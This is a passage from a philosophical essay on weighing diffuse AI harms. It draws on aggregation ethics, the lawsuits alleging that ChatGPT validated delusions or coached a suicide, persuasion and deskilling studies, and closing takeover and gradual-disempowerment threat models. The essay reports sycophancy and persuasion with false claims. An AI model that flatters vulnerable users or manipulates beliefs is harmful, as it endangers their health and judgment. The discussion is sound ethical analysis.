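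One response is to deny that a series of choices must meet the standards that such arguments assume. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) defends limited aggregation this way against a related argument of Horton's. A simpler response is to judge the whole series at once. Each person's claim to the minutes is then a claim to 1.9 years, which is easily relevant to somebody else's claim to one year. Kelleher's distinction between adding harms across different people and adding them within one person's life supports this simpler response. The main objection to adding harms is that people are separate and nobody lives through the total. But a user lives through all of her own conversations, so this objection gives us no reason to assess them one by one.

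The natural unit for judging harm is therefore a person's whole use of the system, including later versions. Otherwise a company could release 20 updates that each made its users very slightly lonelier and dismiss every one as trivial, even if the users ended up with no friends.

Even so, 101 days lost in scattered minutes may not be as bad as 101 days in hospital. Most of Temkin's audiences refused to add up mosquito bites in this way, even though one person suffered them all. A user who loses a minute in each conversation may never lose anything she would miss, whereas slightly bad advice about another user's marriage could end it over several years. Limited aggregation implies opposite conclusions about these two users, and researchers would have to follow people for years to know which is more typical.

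## Small risks of grave harm spread over many people

Limited aggregation lets us ignore a harm that is trivial for each person, but it is hard to say whether a tiny risk of death is trivial. Francis's *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) gives a figure of roughly one in ten million for an American's risk of dying on an average car trip. Few Americans would give up much to avoid that risk. Yet if a billion people each run it once, about 100 will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 10^43.

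This is pattern B, the hard case for anyone who rejects full aggregation, because one decision barely changes the prospects of each of a billion people but kills about a hundred of them.

### From a death to headaches in two steps

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used risks like these to argue that enough headaches are worse than a death. He relies on two premises:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
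- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Norcross thinks most people who dislike this conclusion already accept its premises.

He supports the premise about a single death with the example of a deadly gas, which Dougherty (2013) recounts in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. Someone can direct the gas at one person, who will certainly die, or spread it over five million people, each of whom then has a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Spreading the gas would kill five people on average, and the chance that it would kill nobody is only e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. Most people would direct it at the one person, but that judgement comes from counting deaths. If we look at each person's prospects instead, the one person is sure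 to die while each of the five million is almost sure to live, and it is less clear that the gas should be directed at the one.

To support the premise about headaches, Norcross points out that people drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller, which slightly raises their risk of death. It seems better that they go, even if five million of them go separately. His one-in-a-million risk is about ten times that of an average car trip, but he could use 50 million people and a one-in-ten-million risk instead. A more serious problem is that the example shows only that the trip is worth the risk for each driver beforehand. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches is as bad as a death can agree that each driver chose sensibly and still think that five dead drivers are a worse result than five million headaches.

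We therefore accept the gas example because we count deaths, and the pharmacy example because we weigh each person's prospects. Someone who believes in full aggregation can accept both, since they add everything up anyway. Others may have accepted each premise for a reason that would lead them to doubt the other.

Norcross's conclusion also concerns only which outcome is better, so someone who shares Kelleher's view of limited aggregation could accept it. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, thinks non-consequentialists will reject Norcross's assumptions.

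### Repeating the risk

Dougherty makes a similar argument without mentioning better or worse outcomes. He starts with two claims. The first is that you may not let someone die to cure many other people's headaches. The second is that you may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as when you drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway, or serve a guest raw fish.

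To show that these claims conflict, Dougherty imagines a person who has swallowed poison and will have a headache and then die. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save the person's life but won't help the headache. The chancy one will almost certainly do both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. In outline, the argument is:

1. You may bring the chancy antidote to one person.
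2. If you may bring it to one person, you may bring it to any number of people in turn.
3. If you bring it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. So you may make this result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. So you may cure about a billion headaches instead of saving a life.

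After a billion antidotes, the chance that somebody has died is about 63 per cent, and after ten billion it is over 99.99 per cent.

Dougherty expects resistance to step 2, and quotes Parfit's view that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we take it a very large number of times. He replies with the example of someone who wonders, after leaving home, whether the gas is on. Whether to go back on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's risk and Tuesday's inconvenience, whatever happened last week. If avoiding all the trips back isn't worth the combined risk, avoiding any one of them isn't worth its own risk. Similarly, bringing Smith the chancy antidote doesn't change the risk that Roberts will face tomorrow.

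Kirkpatrick objects that "may" is ambiguous. It could be that you may bring the chancy antidote to any one person but not to all of them. Similarly, two harmless acts can each be permissible alone but break a promise together. Step 2 is plausible if it means that each act is permissible by itself, but the rest of the argument works only if the whole series is permissible.

This is a real gap, but it helps a person who drives friends to airports more than it helps an AI company. A company that sends an update to a billion users affects them all in one act, so it needs permission for the whole set. Dougherty also assumes that the risks are independent, so step 3 would fail if most of the risk came from a rare flaw that all users shared.

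Dougherty doesn't say which of the two claims we should give up. We would lose a main objection to utilitarianism if we gave up the claim about trade-offs. He notes that giving up the claim about risks would mean we had to stop offering people lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses.

### Two tests for one product decision

Under the ex ante test, we judge a risky act by each person's prospects. The strength of a person's claim against the act is the harm she risks multiplied by its probability, minus her expected gain. Under the ex post test, if we know that somebody will die from the act, we judge it as we would if we knew who it would be.

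Suppose a company can make its chatbot more agreeable. Each of a billion users would get enjoyment worth ten minutes of healthy life, but would also run an extra one-in-ten-million risk of death because the new version occasionally encourages something dangerous. At 40 years lost per death, each user would lose about two minutes of life in expectation. The company can expect about 100 deaths, with a 95% chance that the number falls between 80 and 120.

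| Way of judging | What the company compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | For each user, ten minutes gained and about two minutes lost | Make the change |
| Ex post, with limited aggregation | Forty years lost by a person who dies and ten minutes gained by any other user | Keep the old version |
| Full aggregation | About 19,000 years gained and 4,000 years lost in total | Make the change |

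The ex post verdict depends on the relevance test, because ten minutes of enjoyment is far too little to count against a death. Full aggregation agrees with the ex ante test here. Every user gets the same mixture of enjoyment and risk, so if that prospect is good for each user, it is also good in total.

### Frick's defence of the ex ante test

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante test as part of Scanlon's theory of what we can justify to each person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

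- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed, and otherwise does nothing.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

About 1,000 children would die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, so Vaccine 1 is better than both on the ex post test. Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

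His argument first supposes that only one child, Ann, has the virus, and that life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99 (0.999 × 10). A doctor who cared only about Ann would therefore choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million children. If a child then dies, the doctor can truthfully tell the parents that the vaccine was in that child's interest when she chose it. She could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would certainly fail.

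Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion but calls the argument "very seductive". He reports that Scanlon, who had used the ex post test, later changed his mind and credited Frick. A company could defend its more agreeable chatbot in the same way, because each user stood to gain about eight minutes. Critics who would forbid the change for the sake of the 100 who will die have to explain why every user should get a version that gives them worse prospects.

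### Named victims and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Dougherty quotes, observed in 1968 that people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but will hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals will cause a few more deaths. The girl is an identified victim, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, because we know that some of them will die but not which ones. This difference can matter a great deal under the ex ante test.

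Francis imagines that we can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker's risk of being picked is one in 10,000. If we combine limited aggregation with the ex ante test, a claim that weak isn't relevant to Ted's, so we should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis regards this as a decisive objection to combining the two.

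Frick answers that claims based on people's prospects are only one part of morality, and that the effects of our acts on well-being can also justify saving the 800. But those effects can't simply add up, or enough headaches would again outweigh a death. Francis argues that if Frick could explain why deaths add up here and headaches don't, that explanation would make the ex ante test unnecessary.

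Rüger objects that the ex ante test gives too much weight to what people happen to know. Suppose doctors have found out which 1,000 children Vaccine 3 would fail, but they lose the names when a computer breaks down. The vaccine would still fail the same children. Yet as far as anyone knows, it now has a 99.9 per cent chance of working for each child, so Frick has to permit it.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. We must choose whether he shoots at one box of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at 25 boxes of heavy glass, disfiguring the hostages inside and leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If the glass is clear and we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both tests require us to spare her. If the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary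 box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante test then requires us to let him kill someone, although only the colour of the glass has changed.

Frick would allow a vaccine to go ahead if identifying the children it would fail were possible but very expensive, because there are justifiable limits on what doctors must spend on finding out. A company that could cheaply find out whom its product endangers does not have that excuse. If the ex ante test excused ignorance regardless of the cost of finding out, a company could pass it by staying ignorant.

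### Making room for risk in limited aggregation

The ex post test also has problems. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that it would stop governments from treating minor ailments whenever the money could instead save one life, and would even forbid driving to the shops for popcorn and chocolate. Francis gives the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Making them accounts for perhaps 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy, and air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet few people think it obvious that airlines should give them up.

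Francis also thinks the ex post test breaks the rule that we should compare people's claims one at a time. Suppose 99 million people must each enter a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone whose number comes up will die. We can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. The chance of a death is 99 per cent, so under the ex post test we should stop the lottery. If Bill alone had to enter, with one ticket, we could clearly save the fingers instead. But Bill runs the same one-in-100-million risk in both cases, and no other entrant runs a greater one. If we may save the fingers despite Bill's claim when he enters alone, Francis argues, we may still do so when millions of people have claims exactly like his.

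Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the tests by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Francis combines them differently, by separating two questions that limited aggregation usually answers with one number:

- Does a person's claim count against a stronger one? That depends on the full harm she risks, however unlikely it is.
- Can her claim prevent weaker claims from counting, and how much does it add to the total? That depends on the harm multiplied by its probability.

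A New Yorker with a one-in-10,000 risk of death therefore has a claim that counts against Ted's, because she too could die, and the 800 expected deaths outweigh one. If a company could either rescue one named user from certain death or remove a flaw that gave each of a billion users a one-in-ten-million risk of death, Francis would favour removing the flaw, while the standard ex ante view would favour rescuing the named user.

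Lazar starts from what people owe to strangers. He imagines terrorists about to attack a subway station and an airport. The two attacks would kill the same number of people on average, but the subway attack would spread the risk over more people. It seems that you would have to accept the same amount of risk to stop either attack. So Lazar compares one person's prospects with the harms that others would actually suffer, discounting each harm for its improbability and adding up the relevant ones. If the total is large enough that the person would have to give way, she has no claim. Voorhoeve would compare her with only one other individual at a time.

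On Lazar's view, someone with a 90 per cent risk of death has a claim to be saved that no number of minor headaches can override. A one-in-10,000 risk may not give someone such a claim, because Lazar thinks a person could plausibly be required to accept that risk to spare others nine million headaches. When the competing risks are all risks of death, Lazar's final version of the theory favours preventing the larger expected number of deaths.

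Both theories make the large concession that enough small harms can outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die. If one unknown person among a billion will die unless we let a multitude have headaches, Lazar thinks nobody has a claim, and we may do whatever produces the most expected well-being. Francis accepts that preventing enough migraines in Texas can take priority over preventing the death of one randomly chosen Californian. Joe Horton finds it bizarre that we must save a named person however many trivial harms result, but need not save an unnamed one. Francis replies that someone who is sure to die has a powerful complaint about being abandoned, while nobody has such a complaint when everyone's risk is tiny. That explains the difference, but statistical victims still get little more protection than full aggregation would give them.

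### When most users are merely flattered

The company's change looked acceptable ex ante because every user ran the same risk. Sycophancy probably doesn't spread risk evenly, since the mentally ill users Winecoff worried about face more danger than others. If all 100 deaths occurred among a million vulnerable users, each of them would run a one in 10,000 risk of death, an expected loss of about 35 hours of life, in return for ten minutes of enjoyment. The average risk across all users would still be one in ten million, but the company could no longer tell every user that the change is in their interest.

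Every view discussed here must now take into account something besides mild flattery. Full aggregation counts all 100 deaths but still allows the change, because the total enjoyment is worth more than the lost years. The ex post test with limited aggregation counts the deaths and ignores the enjoyment. On the ordinary ex ante view and on Francis's, each vulnerable user has a claim worth about 35 hours. If a competing claim must be at least a tenth as strong to be relevant, as in the earlier illustration, ten minutes of enjoyment doesn't count, and the company should keep the old version.

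Lazar's answer is less certain. He thinks nobody has to suffer a minor headache to spare a stranger a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Giving up a little flattery is easier than that, so people might still have to do it. If they must, the vulnerable users keep their claims and the company should not make the change. If they need not, their enjoyment counts, and the total enjoyment could decide whether the company should make the change.

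The ex ante views can miss the harm if nobody can tell vulnerable users from the rest, since everyone's risk then looks like one in ten million. In practice, a user who has been psychotic may know about her higher risk when the company doesn't. Francis limits his solution to cases where the decision-maker and the people affected have the same information, and leaves cases like hers open. OpenAI has some imperfect information from its checks for signs of psychosis and suicidal planning.

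Ten minutes is also a generous estimate of the benefit. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a user can enjoy a conversation that leaves her worse off, and then even a tiny extra risk of death is not in her interest.

One lawsuit concerns a kind of harm that doesn't show up in an average. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In December the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court. According to Courthouse News, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built it into a world of conspiracies against him. Soelberg's estate also sued OpenAI, in federal court,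 alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him.

The deaths are established, but the claim that ChatGPT helped cause them is an allegation. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His ruling concerned overlap with the state proceedings and did not settle what caused the deaths.

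Causation is also the central dispute in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family accuses ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Even if both claims are true, other replies could have made things worse. To decide whether they did, a court has to judge what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

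In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including those over Raine's death and the Soelberg killings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July the number of suits had grown to about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). These figures don't give a rate of harm, because some families never see the conversations or never sue, and some who sue may be wrong about the cause.

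If the allegations about Soelberg are true, OpenAI could not offer Adams's family the justification that Frick's doctor offers to parents. Any enjoyment from the conversations went to her son, while she bore part of the risk. To defend that risk ex ante, the company would have to argue that it was small enough for other people's benefits to outweigh it.

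## Which harms can be undone

If Suzanne Adams's estate wins its case against OpenAI, the court can award it money and the company can change ChatGPT to stop feeding delusions like her son's, but neither would bring her back. The argument for gradual release depends on developers being able to notice and repair the damage early systems do, so it matters what counts as repair.

### Who recovers, and what they get back

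The claim that a harm is recoverable is vague unless it specifies who can recover (a person, a population or humanity), what they regain, how long recovery takes and what it requires. A woman who loses her savings by following a chatbot's advice may save the same amount again. If that takes her 20 years, she gets back the money but not the years she would have spent in the house she meant to buy.

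Stopping a cause is also different from repairing its effects. OpenAI ended the flattery for everyone when it rolled back its sycophantic update, but a user who had stopped taking his medication because ChatGPT praised the idea still had to start taking it again, and the rollback did not undo anything he had done in the meantime.

Withdrawing or changing an AI system to undo a harm can also hurt its users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot colder, the user felt something like grief and stopped using it. This account comes from a single Reddit post, so it can't show how common such reactions are.

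The same event can be recoverable for one party and final for another:

| Harm | The people it strikes | Their population | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of bad advice about a quarrel | Usually recover, if the friendship survives | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A suicide | Never recover | Goes on, though a family may not recover | Unaffected |
| A plague like the Black Death | The dead never recover | Regains its numbers over generations | Goes on |
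| Extinction | Never recover | Never recovers | Never recovers |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly ranks AI risks by severity. Individual and local harms stay contained. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's people or more but allow eventual recovery, as the Black Death did after killing a third of Europe. Existential harms prevent humanity from ever regaining its full potential. A suicide belongs in the lowest class, although it is as final for the person who dies as extinction would be. The ranking is useful for setting priorities, but a contained harm is not necessarily reversible.

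### The value of being able to take a release back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher were writing about wild land. A company that leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but once it builds, it can't restore the valley. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this option value.

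Suppose releasing an AI system brings benefits worth 100 in each of two periods, but the system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do harm worth 2,000 in the second. The developer learns whether it is dangerous by the end of the first period.

| | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the system in time | 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
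| The developer can't withdraw it in time | 100 + 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |

If withdrawal works, a developer that releases now collects the first period's benefit of 100 either way, and gives up the second period's 100 only if the system turns out to be dangerous. If withdrawal fails, the expected harm of 200 cancels the benefits of both periods. A developer that waits loses the first 100 but never releases a dangerous system. The danger is equally likely and equally large in both cases, but releasing now is better than waiting only if withdrawal works.

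These figures are based on the assumption that waiting reveals the danger, for example because the developer spends the first period testing the system in a laboratory. Supporters of early release object that some faults appear only in real use. If they are right, a developer that waits learns nothing. The expected harm of 200 would still exceed the benefit of 100, so the developer should never release the system, and waiting would be worth nothing.

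Each side may be only partly right. Let w be the chance that withdrawing a dangerous system would still prevent the harm, and let q be the share of dangerous systems that laboratory tests would catch. Releasing now is worth 190w. Waiting is worth 190q − 100, if the tests raise no false alarms and any dangerous system they miss does its full harm. If that figure is negative, the developer can drop the system and get zero. With tests that catch 90 per cent of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 71. Releasing now is better than waiting if w is 0.5, when it is worth 95, but worse if w is 0.2, when it is worth 38.

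If a harm is discovered only after the damage is done, w is close to zero, no matter how quickly the developer can switch the system off.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol is the main historical reason to doubt that w is high for diffuse harms. People may assume it is high because each person's loss is small and so seems recoverable.

Petrol with a lead additive, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning the petrol. Over the next half-century, cars spread a little lead almost everywhere. A poisoned factory worker has obvious symptoms, but a child who scores 100 on an intelligence test instead of 103 seems normal. In an influential 1979 study of children with no symptoms, Herbert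 Needleman and colleagues found that those with more lead in their baby teeth had lower IQ scores. The United States had begun to reduce the lead in petrol a few years earlier, partly because it ruined catalytic converters, and banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of about 2.6 points per person. Few people would notice such a loss in themselves. But IQ scores follow a bell curve, and if everyone's score fell by 2.6 points, the share of people below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise by about half, from about 2.3 to 3.4 per cent.

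Doctors have not found a way to reverse the damage from lead. Rogan and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2001) gave 780 young children with raised lead levels either a placebo or a drug that helps the body get rid of lead. The drug lowered the lead in the children's blood, but three years later those who took it scored no better on tests than those who took the placebo.

Average blood lead in young American children has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s. The population has largely recovered in that sense, but only because new children have grown up with less lead. Those who grew up breathing lead fumes in the 1960s did not regain the IQ points they had lost, so the harm to them was practically permanent.

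The thinning of the ozone layer was just as diffuse, but the layer is recovering. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which they have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers as the old CFCs break down. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

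The ozone layer is recovering, but the recovery will have taken most of a century, and it comes too late for people who died of skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light. It was possible because nature replaces ozone and because industry could find substitutes for CFCs. The first warning also came from theory, 11 years before anyone reported the hole. Nothing comparable repairs the damage lead does to a developing brain. Whether a diffuse harm can be undone therefore depends on what it damages, and the small size of each person's loss is a poor guide.

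### Do AI's effects last after people stop using it?

The best evidence on whether harms from AI can be undone concerns beliefs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change people's minds about British political issues, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. They asked participants for their views again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 replied. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment, an AI had persuaded people to give more money to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers could find no effect on a new decision to donate.

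Most of the change in opinion had therefore disappeared within a year. In an earlier experiment on British politics, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, less than a hundredth of a point would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small remainder lasts much longer.

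That remainder need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which makes them less likely to correct what they learned.

Some effects have shown no sign of fading after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people each talked to two chatbots, one that tried to shift their moral judgements and one that was neutral. The difference between the chatbots' effects was at least as large two weeks later as it was straight after the conversations, but with so few people, the later result was only just statistically significant. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective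 Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which a conversation with an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The full effect remained after 14 days. Most people would call that a benefit, so a lasting change isn't necessarily a harm.

These experiments followed people after one or a few conversations, so they don't show whether the effects that remained would add up in someone who uses the same chatbot every day for years.

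The loss of skills has caused more alarm, but there is less evidence about whether it lasts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people a series of fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. This probably overstated the gap, because the researchers excluded weak participants by a rule that the AI could help people pass. When they repeated the experiment with a fairer rule, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent. The loss was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

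The session took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Someone who has just had instant answers may, for a few minutes, be reluctant to work hard again, which is very different from losing the ability to do fractions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a similar design but a workplace-style problem. People who had used AI did no worse once they lost access to it, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

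The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes evidence over a longer period, from a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who search the bowel for growths with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious spots, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent in procedures done without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out criticisms of the study, including that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, and that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

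The Polish doctors still had AI for some of their patients, so their results don't show what happens when doctors no longer have it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway. They recorded how often thirteen doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 5,013 procedures carried out before, during and after the doctors used AI.

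| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but that improvement didn't clearly last. A modest loss of skill is still possible, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Even so, the results are reassuring, and they are better evidence on recovery than the Polish study.

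*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that a lost skill is in principle easy to restore, because the person only has to start practising again. But practice takes time that a hospital may not have. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients describe how their "rusty intuitions" turned into a noticeable loss of ability. One said that if their AI tool failed for a week, "the ground will give way before we remember how to stand." These are a few people's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest a harm that would become apparent only when the tool stopped working.

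Reliance on AI for help that people would otherwise ask of each other seems at least partly reversible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became very slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

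This rare comparison with life without AI suggests that ordinary use makes people slightly lonelier and that a two-week break undoes at least some of the effect. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again. This may be because the two-week group was still using AI less than the others, as its members reported, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. More people had also dropped out of the one-day group, which makes the result less certain. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break. Their loneliness may have built up over the years, but if so, a break could still reduce it.

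Most people can also stop using a companion chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to three weeks of either daily conversation with a chatbot or daily word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people assigned to the chatbot were still using it, while 40 of the 65 assigned to word games were still playing them. These people had not sought out a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who had, users of the companion service Character.AI, twice about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered both times, 108 had given up chatbots. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with less human contact. But users chose for themselves whether to continue, so unhappiness may have been part of the reason they stayed.

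On this evidence, most of AI's known effects on adults look reversible, more like damage to the ozone layer than like lead poisoning, and many fade much faster than the ozone layer recovers. The large gap in the evidence is childhood. Lead did its worst damage to developing brains, while most of these trials studied adults who had learned to write, calculate and make friends before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A pupil can catch up on a term's mathematics, but researchers don't yet know what happens to someone who has had an AI do the difficult part of every task since the age of six, because the first such people are still at school.

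### How recoverable harms can become unrecoverable

A person or society can recover from a harm only if the means of recovery survive. In the radiation department, each staff member could relearn manual planning as long as someone there could still teach it. If the department keeps using AI until the last person who can teach it retires, it may lose the skill for good, even though no individual suffered more than a reversible loss. Several writers fear that something similar could happen to whole societies.

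Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Diffuse harms would then lead to the concentrated catastrophe.

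Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have destroyed people's trust in the news, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into vital networks, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot and no longer believe the officials who try to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each of the earlier harms has removed something people would have needed to recover from the blackout.

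This is a thought experiment. Its evidence comes from research on other systems, such as electrical grids in which one failed power station overloads the next, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but weak evidence that the world couldn't recover from one. Most economies were growing again within a year or two, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines.

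*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions without a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and those that hold out will lose to their rivals. People would then have less bargaining power, and institutions would have less reason to give them what they want.

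Influence lost in this way would be hard to regain because people would have only their remaining influence to do it with. If voters persuaded the state to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, they would rely for income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A state with AI surveillance and automated police could also stop a protest before it grew. The economy might be booming and most people comfortable, so nothing would look like an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues call the result effectively irreversible and think it could end in human extinction.

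As evidence, they cite countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. They also cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. These examples support parts of the mechanism. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens for revenue, even if that dependence helped create them. There is also no close historical test of the main claim, because no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

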